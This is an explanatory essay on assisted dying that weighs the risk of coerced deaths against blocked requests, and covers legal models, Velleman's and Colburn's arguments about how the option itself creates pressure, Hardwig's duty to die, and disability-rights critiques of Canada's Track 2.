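# Preventing coerced death while keeping a right to exit real

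## What an exit procedure does and how it can fail

A right to exit is a person's right to end their own existence, with help where they need it. Some countries have legalized one form of it, assisted dying, in which someone helps a person die at that person's request. Either the person or a clinician performs the final act. An exit procedure is the set of steps between the request and the point where someone carries it out or refuses it, unless the person withdraws it first. Supporters see these procedures as a way for people to decide how their own lives end. Opponents, including many disability-rights groups, doubt that any procedure can screen out requests made under pressure from others.

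An exit procedure can fail in two opposite ways. One is to allow a coerced death, in which a person asks to die because of threats, manipulation or pressure. Suppose a woman with advanced cancer depends on her son for meals, washing and company, and he tells her he will stop coming unless she applies to die. She completes every document correctly, answers the doctors calmly and dies.

A blocked exit is the refusal, obstruction or indefinite delay of a free and competent request. In Spain, a regional commission must approve each request before anyone may act on it. *Assisted dying in practice* (Scobie, Hutchings and colleagues, 2025), a review of 15 jurisdictions for the Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, reports that approval in Spain usually takes 30 to 40 days. It also reports that 152 applicants there, almost 30 per cent, died before approval in 2022. For someone with two weeks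 to live, a month's wait has the same effect as a refusal. Not all 152 cases were blocked exits, however, since the commission would presumably have refused some of the requests.

The example of blocking comes with a count because the statistics include applicants who die waiting. The example of coercion is imaginary because, when coercion succeeds, the file looks like any other and the person who could have corrected it is dead.

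An exit procedure can fail by approving a coerced request or by blocking a free one, and it is easy to prevent either failure alone. A state that forbids every exit approves no coerced requests, but it also blocks every free one. Relatives may also still drive people to suicide outside the law. A state that grants every request immediately blocks nobody, but a woman whose son threatened her into asking dies the same afternoon. Keeping both failures reasonably rare is hard because assessors, the people whose judgment the procedure requires before a request can proceed, cannot directly observe whether a request is free. They have to rely on signs that can mislead them, since some free people hesitate or bring an overbearing relative, and some coerced people have rehearsed their answers.

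An invented example shows the trade-off between preventing coerced deaths and allowing free exits. Of 1,000 requests, 20 come from coercion. If assessors catch 80 per cent of the coerced requests and wrongly stop 5 per cent of the free ones, there will be 4 coerced deaths and 49 blocked exits. If stricter assessors catch 95 per cent of the coerced requests but stop 20 per cent of the free ones, there will be 1 coerced death and 196 blocked exits. The stricter assessment prevents 3 more coerced deaths and wrongly refuses 147 more people. People who accept these figures can still disagree about whether that is an improvement. Those who favour strictness argue that death is irreversible, whereas a person wrongly refused can apply again. The usual reply is that many applicants have no time to apply again, and spend the time they have left in a condition they had competently decided to leave.

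Better information can reduce both errors, whereas more suspicion reduces one by increasing the other. An assessor who talks to the woman without her son in the room is more likely to learn of the threat. Private interviews also make assessors more likely to clear an applicant whose relatives are only anxious.

### The steps of a procedure

National procedures differ considerably in the number and order of their steps, but Scobie and colleagues found a common pathway, which runs roughly as follows.

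1. The person makes a formal request, which establishes who is asking and that the process began with them.
2. A clinician gives information about the illness, its likely course and the other care available, so that nobody chooses death in ignorance of an alternative.
3. An assessor judges the person's capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision, in order to stop requests from people who do not grasp what they are asking for.
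4. The assessor checks for pressure, because a person can understand a decision perfectly well and still be making it out of fear of somebody else.
5. A second clinician gives an independent opinion, to catch the first one's errors.
6. A waiting period gives a passing wish time to pass.
7. The person confirms the request one last time, so that nobody dies on the strength of a decision they have since abandoned.
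8. The person or a clinician performs the act, usually with a professional present, to carry out the decision under conditions in which the person can still stop.
9. A committee or official reviews the case afterwards, to find breaches and correct the practice of those who will handle later requests.

The checks for capacity and for pressure are easy to confuse, but the case of the woman with cancer shows why they should be separate. She would pass a test of memory and reasoning because her capacity is intact, but her request isn't voluntary. A decision is voluntary when it is the person's own and not the product of other people's coercion or manipulation. Philosophers dispute whether voluntariness also requires acceptable alternatives, which matters a great deal for people whose alternatives are poor.

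Countries also differ in when they review cases. According to Scobie and colleagues, the Netherlands and Belgium do so only after the death, while Spain does so before and after. A review after the death is too late to protect the person who died, though doctors may be more careful if they expect one. A review beforehand can prevent a coerced death, but it adds the delay shown in the Spanish figures.

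Nearly all of these steps can only stop or slow a request. Most of the protection against a blocked exit comes from rules attached to the steps, such as deadlines for the assessors or a right of appeal. The Spanish commissions work under such rules. Two members, a doctor and a lawyer, examine each request. The lawyer has seven days to report, and if the two disagree, the full commission must decide within 20 days. Without such limits, a procedure could include every safeguard on the list and still leave requests unanswered.

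### Three legal models

Most laws that permit assisted dying resemble one of three models. *Novel beings and assisted nonexistence* (Black, 2021) illustrates these with Oregon, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

Oregon's model requires that the patient be terminally ill and self-administer the drug. Under the state's Death with Dignity Act, in force since 1997, a patient must be at least 18, be able to make and communicate health care decisions, and have a disease that will lead to death within six months. Two physicians must confirm this. The doctor then writes a prescription, and the patient alone decides whether to use it, which many never do. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) reports that 5,520 people have received a prescription since the law passed, and that 3,691 of them (67 per cent) are known to have died by using it. Most of the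 other American states with such laws have followed Oregon's pattern.

Ending a life on request and assisting a suicide remain crimes in the Netherlands, but a 2002 act exempts doctors from punishment if they meet its "due care" criteria. The request must be voluntary and carefully considered, and the patient must know their situation and prospects. Their suffering must be unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and there must be no reasonable alternative. The patient need not be dying. Dutch courts have accepted suffering without a physical cause but, as Black notes, have excluded people who are tired of life and have no recognisable medical condition. Minors can apply from the age of 12, but need their parents' agreement until they are 16.

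Article 115 of Switzerland's criminal code punishes people who encourage or assist a suicide only if they act from selfish motives. The helper need not be a doctor, and the article sets no age limit and lists no illnesses, which has allowed non-profit associations to arrange assisted deaths. Only the person who wants to die may perform the final act. Doctors face stricter rules because a prescription must accord with good medical practice, and it is unclear how far that practice extends. In *Gross v Switzerland*, a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that the country had no clear, state-approved guidelines for people whose death is not imminent, but the judgment lost its force when the court's Grand Chamber declared the case inadmissible. The motive test applies directly to a relative who hopes to inherit, but it offers less protection to a person under pressure whose helper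 is unselfish.

The choice between the Oregon and Dutch criteria changes how much harm each failure does. Under Oregon's rule, everyone eligible has less than six months to live, so a coerced death usually takes months from a person, whereas under the Dutch suffering test it may take decades. But a rule limited to the dying excludes the people who face the longest suffering. Black quotes Lord Neuberger, a judge who argued in a 2014 British case that there is more justification for helping someone die if they have years of unwanted life ahead than if they have a few months.

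In September 2026, when a new law took effect in Illinois, assisted dying was lawful in 13 American states and Washington, D.C., according to Schorsch's *Illinois residents who are terminally ill can now end their lives*. Canada, New Zealand, most of Australia and several European countries, including Belgium, Austria and Spain, also allow it, as do Colombia, Ecuador and Uruguay, according to Týden.cz's July 2026 overview, *Asistovanou sebevraždu povoluje jen několik zemí, podobně jako eutanazii*. France passed a law dated 18 August 2026, which Lombard expects to take practical effect in 2027 (*Lois sur la fin de vie*, 2026). Portugal has a law that is not in force, and Slovenia suspended its own after a referendum, according to Le360's *Vote sur l’aide à mourir en France*. The Scottish Parliament rejected a bill by 69 votes to 57 in March 2026, according to the German right-to-die society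 DGHS. In September, the House of Commons rejected the bill for England and Wales by 286 to 270 after a debate in which opponents warned of coercion, according to the Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026).

### A liberty to die and a claim to help

All three models protect the helper from punishment. The rights of the person who wants to die are a separate matter. The phrase "right to die" can mean a liberty to die, where nobody may stop you, or a claim to assistance, where somebody must help you. A person who can act alone needs only the liberty, but without the claim it may be worth nothing to someone who cannot, for example because of paralysis.

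American law mostly stops short of giving patients a claim to help in dying. The Supreme Court declined in 1997 to recognise a federal right to assisted suicide, and JURIST's *New York approves ‘medical aid in dying’ statute, with safeguards* (2026) describes New York's new act as protecting clinicians who follow its terms from prosecution. That protection helps patients only if some clinicians are willing to take part. In Illinois, whose law took effect in September 2026, doctors may decline, though they must help a patient to get a referral. Schorsch found that the state had no directory of willing doctors or pharmacies, and that some hospice patients were already asking about the law while staff had nobody to send them to. Conroy and Stock (2026), in *New law makes medical aid in dying possible*, describe hesitant providers in the Bloomington-Normal area of central Illinois. These reports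 date from the law's first days, and the shortage may ease.

Illinois also requires the patient to take the final step unaided, so even a willing doctor cannot help someone who is physically unable to do so. The French law, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l’aide à mourir* (2026), comes closer to giving patients a claim to assistance because it allows a doctor or nurse to perform the act for a person who is unable to.

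It is hard to settle who would owe the help, because many people who accept the liberty would not force a doctor to take part in a death. But the claim could be against a health service rather than any particular doctor, and the service could meet it with volunteers if it found enough of them. A strict duty to help could also remove an informal safeguard. A doctor who is free to refuse can do so because of a bad feeling about the patient's son, without any proof. A strict duty would prevent this unless it lapsed whenever there was reason to suspect pressure.

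### Uploads and the power of a controller

An upload is a human mind that runs as software, made by copying a brain in enough detail. None exists yet, but an upload would depend entirely on its host, the company or person running the computer. It might be unable to end its existence except by asking the host to do it, so it would need a claim to assistance more than anyone else.

The host would be a controller, a party with practical power over a person's conditions of life and means of exit. Prisons are already controllers, since they decide where inmates sleep, whom they see, and what help can reach them. But existing controllers have limited power. In the example of the woman with cancer, the son controlled her care, but he still had to get her past two doctors who did not answer to him, and he could not have altered her memories to make her request sincere.

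A host could make an upload's surroundings miserable, isolate it, or edit its desires until it asked to die, then delete it and present the request as evidence of consent. The host could also ignore a freely made request indefinitely, or delete the upload and later restart it from a backup. A company that pays for the computing may want the upload gone, while a company that sells the upload's work has a strong incentive to keep it running. Unless someone else had access to the machine, an outside assessor trying to find out what had happened would have to rely on the host's own records.

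## How the option of dying can itself create pressure

A person can come under pressure to die even when nobody around them wants them dead. Structural pressure to die comes from poverty, a lack of care or social attitudes rather than from an identifiable person. Some philosophers think a law allowing assisted dying can add to this pressure merely by giving people the choice.

The philosopher David Velleman gives the best-known version of this argument in *Against the Right to Die* (1992). He accepts that death is sometimes a benefit and that some patients have a moral claim to help in dying. But he doubts that the law should turn this claim into a right that patients can exercise on request, though he says he is far from a final judgment.

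Velleman argues that having the option of assisted dying would harm some patients even if no patient ever chose wrongly. Opponents often worry that patients will choose death by mistake, but he sets this worry aside by supposing that nobody accepts death unless it is the best option they have left.

### Options that people are better off without

Velleman argues that an extra option can harm even someone who never makes mistakes and is free to decline it. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining, and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who asked whether more choice is always better.

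In one of Schelling's cases, a union leader's members refuse to approve a pay cut. He can truthfully tell management that he has no power to offer one, and management may settle without it. If the members give him that power, management can hold out for the cut. He must then accept it or call a strike, and either is worse than the deal he might have had without the power.

Dworkin's example is a night cashier in a convenience store who would rather not be able to open the safe. He knows that he would sensibly open it if someone pointed a gun at him, and robbers know it too, which makes the store worth robbing.

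Velleman adds the case of a dinner invitation. Once invited, you can accept or decline, but you can no longer stay at home without having refused anybody. You might accept and still wish that the host had never asked. The host could not have avoided this by first asking whether you wanted an invitation, because that question is just as awkward to answer. Offers can also convey a judgment. A teacher who offers a pupil extra lessons implies that the pupil is falling behind, and a pupil who was doing well may lose confidence and end up needing the lessons.

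### Staying alive by default

Velleman compares an offer of assisted dying to a dinner invitation, which takes away the option of staying home without having declined. Most people are alive by default, and nobody regards their survival as a choice. Once a doctor offers a patient help to die, her relatives can see her staying alive as her choice. People hold each other responsible for their choices and ask for reasons, so she may have to explain why she is still alive.

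Velleman argues that a seriously ill person often can't ignore the demand to justify staying alive, as a healthy person could, because illness may have taken away most of her activities and left the company of other people as her main reason to live. She keeps that company partly because others see her as a reasonable person, and she risks losing it if she cannot justify to them her choice to go on living. She must also make her case to relatives who bear the cost of her care, in a culture that he considers "extremely hostile" to defences of a passive and dependent life.

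Velleman thinks a patient can feel pressure to die even if her relatives don't push her, though some will. Families find the subject hard to discuss openly, so she has to guess what they think, and she can reasonably guess that they have noticed the advantages of her death. She may then decide that dying is better than living on under suspicion.

He compares this with duelling in a society obsessed with honour. A man there who declines a challenge loses his reputation, so it can be rational for him to fight. If the law effectively prevents duels, he hasn't declined anything, and he keeps both his reputation and his life. Someone who defends duelling as a private matter between consenting adults overlooks that the right to duel gave the duellists their reason to consent.

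A patient may also think of her death as a gift to her family. People often refuse generous gifts by making them impossible to give, as when someone says "I can't let you do that for me". A family could not refuse this gift if the law protected the patient's power to give it. Velleman concludes that a right to die would commit society to the view that death is never too much to ask, though he admits he doesn't fully understand the ethics of gifts.

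### A worked example

Suppose Anna is seriously ill but still enjoys her life. Living without being offered assisted dying is worth 10 to her. Living after declining an offer is worth only 4, because she would feel that her family thought her selfish. Accepting death is worth 5. Once a doctor makes the offer, she can choose only between 4 and 5, so it is rational for her to accept. The offer has left her 5 points worse off than if nobody had made it, even though she chose correctly.

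The general formula for the value of an option to die is:

value of the option = the better of (living after declining, dying) − living by default

For Anna this is 5 − 10 = −5. The belief that an unwanted option can't hurt assumes that people who decline it are as well off as they were before it was offered. If Anna could decline and still have 10, the option would be worth 10 − 10 = 0 to her. The table adds two more invented patients.

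| Patient | Alive by default | Alive after declining | Accepting death | Best choice | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 4 | 5 | Accept | −5 |
| Carl | 10 | 6 | 5 | Decline | −4 |
| Maria | 1 | 1 | 5 | Accept | +4 |

Carl never asks to die, so no register of assisted deaths records his loss. Anna's death would be recorded, but nothing in her file would look wrong. She has capacity, and if an assessor interviewed her alone, she could truthfully say that nobody had asked her to die. A private interview may expose the threatening son, but nobody has threatened Anna.

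Maria suffers so badly that her life is worth only 1 to her, with or without the offer, and she gains 4 from the offer. If every patient were like Anna or Maria, and if it made sense to add up their gains and losses, the offer would do more good than harm whenever more than five-ninths of them were like Maria. Velleman doesn't estimate the real proportion.

### Which parts of the argument are empirical

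Most of Velleman's premises are claims about how people behave, which he supports with analogies rather than data. For his argument to work, relatives must come to see a patient's survival as her choice and think less of her for it, or she must at least believe that they do. The resulting harm to her must also outweigh what other patients gain.

*Making Suicide an Option* (2009), a philosophy blog post, suggests that people take continued life so much for granted that they may keep doing so after legalization, even if a few choose to die. The post also points out that the argument works only while most people reject Velleman's own respect for dependent lives. In a society that shared this respect, Anna could decline without any loss.

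Others find the premises plausible. Stith (2011) argues that families and caregivers may be upset with an infirm person who refuses death when they see it as the sensible option. In *‘Alive by default’*, the bioethicists Symons and Chua (2019) describe the burden as having to justify one's existence to one's epistemic peers (people equally well placed to judge) to seem reasonable. They find the argument particularly interesting because it is consequentialist, judging legalization by its effects as many supporters do. They also call for more research on such burdens. That research would have to include people like Carl, who qualify for assisted dying and never apply.

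The best available data are about who uses assisted dying, rather than whether the option itself creates pressure. *Critique of autonomy‐based arguments against legalising assisted dying* (Petersen and Dige, 2022) cites findings from Oregon and the Netherlands that patients in vulnerable groups do not use assisted dying disproportionately. These findings are evidence against the fear that legalization mainly pushes poor or disabled people towards death. But we can learn little from them about Anna, who could belong to any group, and nothing about Carl.

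### Does social pressure make a request less autonomous?

Petersen and Dige argue that a request to die can be autonomous even if it is made under social pressure. They are answering writers such as the doctor Iona Heath, who thinks it impossible to ensure that a request is free of even slight coercion, because sick people so easily come to see themselves as a burden. Petersen and Dige hold that an autonomous choice requires information, competence and freedom from undue influence. But they argue that other people influence everyone's decisions, and that this influence undermines a choice only if it is coercive or otherwise wrongful. They add that patients can also be pressured to refuse life-prolonging treatment, and that nobody concludes from this that patients should lose the right to refuse it.

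This is a good answer to Heath, but it doesn't answer most of Velleman's argument. In his account, the offer harms Anna by removing the outcome she liked best. She then reasons well and picks the better of the two that remain, so he doesn't need to claim that her request lacks autonomy.

Petersen and Dige answer Velleman more directly by arguing that dying patients usually have to make decisions anyway, for example about artificial feeding. A patient on a ventilator is already alive partly because she hasn't asked her doctors to switch it off, so an offer of assisted dying gives her one more choice among several. This seems right for many patients close to death, but less convincing for someone with a painful chronic illness and decades to live, who may have no life-sustaining treatment to refuse. Velleman's argument is therefore stronger against the Dutch criteria, which admit people who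 are not dying, than against Oregon's six-month rule.

The philosopher Dan Brock objected that if the option of dying harms some patients, the option of refusing treatment must harm some too, yet the law protects it. In a revised version of *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman accepts the comparison. He replies that people have a moral right not to be drugged or cut against their will, so society must tolerate the harm that comes with protecting that right. He recognises no moral right to end one's life, and writes that if he did, he would not consider arguments against protecting it that appeal to the consequences of doing so.

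His conclusion therefore depends on a separate dispute about whether people have that right. Another of Velleman's essays, *A Right of Self-Termination?*, traces the opposing view partly to a presumption that others should defer to a person's own judgment of what is good for them. Someone who accepts that view can still regard Anna's loss as real and try to reduce it, but can't use it as a reason to deny Maria her exit.

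### A right, an offer or a doctor's discretion

Velleman presents his argument as a case against a right to die, but most of his examples involve offers. An invitation is awkward to decline because the host addresses it to you, whereas nobody has to explain why they didn't eat at a restaurant that is open to everyone. A patient who knows that the law permits assisted dying, but hasn't had anyone raise it with her, is closer to the person who didn't eat at the restaurant, because she hasn't declined anything. She may still feel some pressure, particularly if her diagnosis makes her eligible and her family knows it, but less than if a doctor had asked her whether she wanted it.

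People in Germany have had a right of this kind since 2020, without any official offer. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a self-determined death is part of a fundamental right, regardless of age or illness. According to *Critical Medical Ethics as an Approach to the Debate About Assisted Suicide*, no statute yet regulates access, and right-to-die organizations carry out most assisted suicides. The German right doesn't single out the sick as people who might have reason to die, the way a list of qualifying illnesses might seem to. But without a statute, few of the usual steps are compulsory.

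Velleman proposes permitting doctors to provide euthanasia without giving patients a right to it. A doctor could offer it where it would be a benefit, and could withhold it from anyone, including a patient who asked. He thinks no statute could list the circumstances in which the option does harm, because they depend on things like how a patient's family would react if the patient declined. A doctor who knew the family might be able to judge that.

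This would spare the patients who received no offer, but it would increase the pressure on the others. If the law required doctors to mention assisted dying to every eligible patient, no patient could infer anything about herself from the offer. When a doctor makes the offer only to selected patients, each of them can infer that the doctor thinks she might be better off dead, much as the pupil infers that he is falling behind. The proposal also relies on doctors to know which patients are like Anna, although Anna has every reason to hide it.

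The doctor would also become a controller, with no duty to explain a refusal. Maria would have no exit and nobody to appeal to if her doctor disapproved of euthanasia. Velleman concedes that permission alone would leave some patients without a death they urgently needed. He even says he sometimes thinks the best policy would be no policy, with authorities quietly declining to enforce the rules against euthanasia. Having no explicit law would avoid inviting patients to choose death, but it would also mean no second opinion, waiting period or review to catch the threatening son.

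### How the option can make living more voluntary

Under the formula above, having the option can also improve a person's life, the opposite of Anna's case. Ben Colburn, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, argues that this happens. He starts from the philosopher Serena Olsaretti's definition, under which people act non-voluntarily when they act because they have no acceptable alternative. An alternative is unacceptable if it falls below an objective standard, such as a minimum level of well-being, so a man who drinks champagne because he considers nothing else drinkable still drinks it voluntarily.

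*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) uses two of Olsaretti's examples. Daisy wants to leave a desert city, but she would die on the journey. Nobody prevents her from leaving, but she stays non-voluntarily because the alternative is death. Wendy lives happily in a city behind a fence that she cannot cross. She isn't free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because the fence is not her reason for staying.

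*The option of assisted dying is good for you* (Colburn 2019) applies the definition to people who don't want to die. Colburn quotes Melanie Reid, a columnist for *The Times* who has been severely paralysed since 2010. She wrote in 2012 that she thought about suicide most mornings and chose to live for the people who loved her. She knew that she could obtain an assisted death in Switzerland, and having that choice comforted her. Colburn argues that without it she would have felt trapped and her continued life would not have been voluntary. *Autonomy, voluntariness and assisted dying*, the paper behind the post, adds this argument to the familiar case for legalization, which concerns only those who want to die.

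Suppose that for a fourth patient, Tom, life without the option of dying is worth 4, life with it is worth 8, and death is worth 5. Tom chooses to live, and the option is still worth 8 − 4 = 4 to him. Like Carl, he would not appear in any register of assisted deaths.

Colburn and Velleman can both be right, because they describe different people. Tom resembles Daisy, who stays only because she can't get out, while Anna resembles Wendy, who never wanted to leave. A gate in the fence would not make Wendy's life more voluntary, and her neighbours might start to ask why she was still there. Reid's testimony shows that people like Tom exist, but not how many there are. Some of the Oregon patients who never used their prescriptions presumably valued having the choice, as Colburn would expect, but others may have died of their illness before they could use them.

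### Colburn's paradox

The same definition has the uncomfortable consequence that most decisions to die undermine the autonomy of the people who make them, as *Autonomy and End of Life Decisions* (Colburn, 2013) had already argued. Most people who ask to die want to escape pain, dependency or distress that really is unacceptable. They choose death because they have no acceptable alternative, so their choice is non-voluntary. In Colburn's theory, people are fully responsible only for their voluntary choices, and an autonomous life requires that responsibility.

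Many readers will take this as proof that the theory is flawed, since a competent person who chooses to escape agony seems to be a clear example of someone exercising autonomy. One could object that a choice is non-voluntary only when another person forces it, as when a highwayman demands your money or your life, and that no one forces the choice when the cause is illness. Colburn answers that what matters is the options people have, not how they came to have them. He adds that other people are partly responsible for the suffering, because better care could relieve much of it.

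Colburn proposes that the state change the circumstances in which people choose assisted dying rather than forbid it. A ban would trap the person in the condition she had decided to leave, so she would lose autonomy that way instead. A man who joins the army because his family would otherwise starve does so non-voluntarily, but if the state guarantees everyone an adequate income, a man who still joins must have some other reason. Good palliative care and well-designed support for dependent people would do the same for decisions to die, although Colburn accepts that some suffering would remain. He therefore thinks palliative care should accompany legal assisted dying rather than replace it.

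If an assessor used the definition to test individual requests, they would have to refuse Maria, whose alternatives are the worst. Braun (2026) proposes a narrower restriction in *Assisted dying, disability and voluntariness under social injustice*. She argues that a request is not voluntary enough if the suffering behind it comes from injustice that the state is responsible for and could remedy, such as inadequate housing. Maria would pass this test if her pain came from an untreatable disease, but someone suffering because they lack a decent flat would fail it and might have to go on waiting for one. Colburn himself later argued that concerns about disability are not a good argument against legalization.

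### Is there a duty to die?

Velleman fears that some patients will come to feel an obligation to die, while the American philosopher John Hardwig thinks that some people really have one. His essay *Is There a Duty to Die?* (1997) opens with the hostile reaction to Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado who had said that old people have a duty to die. Hardwig blames modern medicine and an individualistic culture for persuading people that they have a right to live however heavy the burden on their families. He thinks this burden can become so great that a person ought not to impose it. In a later book with the same title, he argues for replacing patient-centred bioethics with family-centred bioethics.

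If Hardwig is right, some of the pressure that Velleman counts as harm comes from patients correctly seeing what they owe. One reply is that relatives can choose whether to spend their savings on a dying parent, so the parent need not die to protect them from their own generosity. Hardwig could answer that a devoted daughter will not stop paying, and that her mother can spare her the cost only by dying.

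Critics have also questioned how Hardwig argues. Seay (2002), in *Can There Be a "Duty to Die" without a Normative Theory?*, observes that he does not rely on contrived cases but presses readers to accept the startling implications of their own firmest principles. A reader who finds those implications unbelievable can, however, give up one of the principles. A letter to the *Hastings Center Report*, *To Die or Not to Die*, objects that he begins with personal reflections and then moves into the more hazardous area of health and social policy. A woman may conclude, about her own life, that she owes her children an early death, but a hospital that shared her view would have a reason to encourage her and might save money by doing so. The size of the burden also depends on policy, since a daughter has less to lose if her mother receives good public care.

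Even someone who accepts the duty can deny that others may demand it. *Making Suicide an Option* describes it as admirable if a grandmother who has had all she wants from life prefers to leave her money for her grandchildren's education. But an ideal can be optional, and the paper holds that the harm of feeling pushed into dying early would outweigh the cost of her care.

Some applicants will tell assessors that they owe it to their children to die. Colburn suggests in his earlier paper that such a request can be voluntary, because a moral reason does not force a person as a threat does. Someone who jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby acts voluntarily, even though it would have been wrong to walk past. But when judging whether a person has an acceptable alternative, Colburn also counts harm to people whose welfare she treats as her own. A mother who asks to die because caring for her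 is ruining her children may therefore have no acceptable alternative, and her request may not be voluntary. He doubts that any legal procedure could reliably tell these motives apart. Assessors can at least find out whether more help for the family would change the applicant's mind.

### Who should raise the subject

If the harm comes from having to decline an offer, it matters who raises the subject. Where patients must do so themselves, Anna and Carl never receive an offer, and Maria can identify herself by asking. This rule relies on what patients know about themselves, which Velleman's doctors would have to guess. But Maria may not know about the law, or may be afraid to mention it, so her exit may be blocked without her ever making a request. Some legislatures make this more likely by forbidding doctors to raise the subject. A leaflet in every waiting room would inform her without putting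 a question to Anna. Doctors could also ask patients what they fear most about their illness, which lets patients bring up assisted dying without the doctor proposing it.

Once a patient has asked about assisted dying, a doctor's silence no longer protects her from pressure. *Beneficence‐Based Obligations and Ethics Consultation in Assisted Dying* argues that professionals should then identify alternatives, explain how each could improve the person's life, and respectfully challenge the person with a clear view of what would be best. If a patient suspects that everyone thinks she should die, a doctor who explains why it would be reasonable to live could make it easier for her to decline. Recommending death would make it harder, so it seems safer to let doctors argue for the alternatives but not for dying.

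A procedure could also partly restore staying alive as the default. If a request lapses unless the patient confirms it, she can stay alive by doing nothing. If assessors keep the outcome and their reasons confidential, she can let her family believe that the doctors turned her down. The assessors would still have to give her their reasons, because a patient like Maria could not otherwise challenge a refusal. Anyone too ill to keep confirming a request would need help to do so.

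## The disability-rights critique

Many disabled campaigners oppose assisted dying because they think it would extend the discrimination they already face to a procedure that ends lives. Not Dead Yet UK's *Opposing Assisted Suicide* calls assisted suicide and euthanasia "deadly forms of disability discrimination". This charge combines several claims that can be judged separately. Campaigners say that a law reserving assisted dying for ill or disabled people implies that their lives are less worth saving, and that a lack of care and money pushes people towards death. They also say that assessors undervalue disabled lives, and that safeguards cover the request but not what caused it.

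Disabled people disagree about assisted dying. Colburn (2022), in *Disability‐based arguments against assisted dying laws*, cites a survey of 140 disability rights organisations in the United Kingdom, which found that 84 per cent had said nothing on the subject, 4 per cent were explicitly neutral and 4 per cent were explicitly opposed. Colburn suggests that many of the silent organisations are also neutral, though some may never have discussed it. He quotes a 2015 statement by Disability Rights UK as typical of the neutral groups. Disability Rights UK later raised several objections to a bill for England and Wales in *Why the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) bill does affect Disabled people* (2025).

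Individual disabled people support assisted dying about as much as the general population does, according to studies that Colburn cites. A contributor to the Morning Star, a British newspaper, argued that the impression that disabled people all hold the same view makes it very hard for disabled supporters to speak up. Polls can correct that impression, but they can't establish whether a law is safe, because most disabled people could support a law that endangers a few of them.

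### What eligibility by illness implies

When a recently divorced man in Canada tells a doctor that his life has become unbearable, the doctor will try to keep him alive. A man who says the same after years of paralysis may qualify for help to die. Critics see this difference as a public judgment that the paralysed man's life is less worth saving. Philosophers call this the expressivist objection because it concerns the message of a law rather than its effects.

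Colburn replies that the case for assisted dying rests on the principle that each person must decide what makes their own life worth living and whether it still is, not on comparing lives. He quotes Baroness Hale, a judge in a British case on assisted suicide, who said that society should not tell people what to value about their lives.

This reply seems incomplete. If a person's own judgment were enough, the divorced man's would count as well. *An autonomy-based approach to assisted suicide*, an earlier paper by Braun, explains why it usually doesn't. Supporters of legalization tend to rely on both autonomy, which requires that the request be the person's own, and beneficence, which requires that death be in the person's interests. Many laws treat severe suffering from an irremediable medical condition as the sign that death would be in someone's interests. Such laws therefore do contain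 a judgment, made by someone other than the applicant, about whose death could be a benefit.

Braun proposes keeping the right and dropping the medical requirement, as Germany's constitutional court did. That would answer the objection, but it would also make the divorced man eligible, and only the checks for capacity and voluntariness would remain to prevent coerced or impulsive deaths. Oregon's six-month rule avoids part of the objection by selecting people according to how long they have left to live.

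Some disabled people instead find the prohibition insulting. In one study that Colburn cites, participants feared that others would assume they were incompetent and deny them choices at the end of life. Colburn also quotes the philosopher Christopher Riddle, who thinks denying disabled people this choice "says powerfully damaging things about the disabled".

Abernethy (2026), in *Does Allowing Track 2 MAiD Harm Disabled People?*, disputes the premise of the expressivist objection. The legal scholar Isabel Grant has called it discriminatory to suppose that disability can be worse than death. But she counts every condition that qualifies a Canadian for assisted dying as a disability, including late-stage cancer. Abernethy points out that a cancer patient in agony who says she would rather be dead would then be repeating a discriminatory premise, which he finds deeply implausible. He is right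 about the patient, but she speaks only for herself, so Grant could still object to a government that offers death only to disabled people.

### Canada's extension to people who are not dying

Canada legalized assisted dying in 2016 for people whose natural death had become "reasonably foreseeable". Jean Truchon and Nicole Gladu, two disabled people from Quebec, challenged that condition because it excluded them, and won in the province's Superior Court. Parliament responded in 2021 by opening assisted dying to some people who are not near death. Canadians call this route Track 2, and the original one Track 1.

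Poverty alone doesn't qualify anyone for Track 2. An applicant must have a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability and be in an advanced state of irreversible decline. They must also be suffering intolerably, with no relief they consider acceptable. Critics worry about people who meet these conditions but would not ask to die if they had a suitable home or enough help.

Few Canadians use Track 2. Health Canada's sixth annual report on medical assistance in dying (2025) counted 16,499 assisted deaths in 2024, about 5 per cent of all deaths in the country. Of the assisted deaths, 732 were under Track 2.

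In September 2024, two disabled people and four disability rights organizations challenged Track 2 in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice. They argue that it increases the risk of premature death and worsens the disadvantages disabled people already face. Abernethy's 2026 paper responds to their notice of application, the document that opened the case, and does not predict whether they will win.

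The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a body of independent experts, took the same side in March 2025, recommending that Canada repeal Track 2, including an extension then planned for 2027 to people whose only condition is a mental illness. Its recommendations, which do not bind Canada, follow earlier UN criticism. Stainton reports in *Disability and Assisted Suicide* that a UN special rapporteur on disability was "extremely concerned" after visiting the country, and that her successor raised similar concerns.

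Evidence about social causes comes mainly from Ontario, where the chief coroner set up a committee to review assisted deaths. The committee reported in 2024 that about 28 per cent of the 116 people who died under Track 2 in Ontario in 2023 had lived in the most materially deprived fifth of neighbourhoods, compared with about 21 per cent under Track 1. In one case it examined, a woman with severe chemical sensitivities had struggled to find suitable housing and had become isolated. Members disagreed about how far assessors should have treated such needs as a reason to hold back.

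If Track 2 deaths had been spread evenly across neighbourhoods, about 23 of the 116 people would have come from the most deprived fifth, but about 33 did. Ten additional people in one year is weak evidence of a pattern, and illness itself may explain part of the difference. Long illness makes people poor, because they stop working and have higher costs, so chronically ill people are more likely to be poor than the general public. A better comparison would be with people who have similar illnesses and never ask to die. If the applicants were poorer than that group, poverty would be a more likely cause.

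Critics also suspect that governments have a financial motive to encourage assisted dying. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated in 2020 that assisted dying, including the planned extension of eligibility, would reduce health spending by about 149 million Canadian dollars in 2021. This was less than a tenth of one per cent of health budgets, too little to make it worthwhile for a national government to encourage death. A local official who must pay for one person's round-the-clock care could have a much stronger incentive.

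Colburn answers a related fear, that assisted dying drains money and effort from care for the dying. In Belgium, legalization came with better funding for palliative care, and Quebec's law includes palliative care in a person's right to end-of-life choices. These examples suggest that a government can expand both assisted dying and palliative care. They offer little evidence about wheelchair-accessible flats or home helpers, the services most often missing in the disputed Canadian cases.

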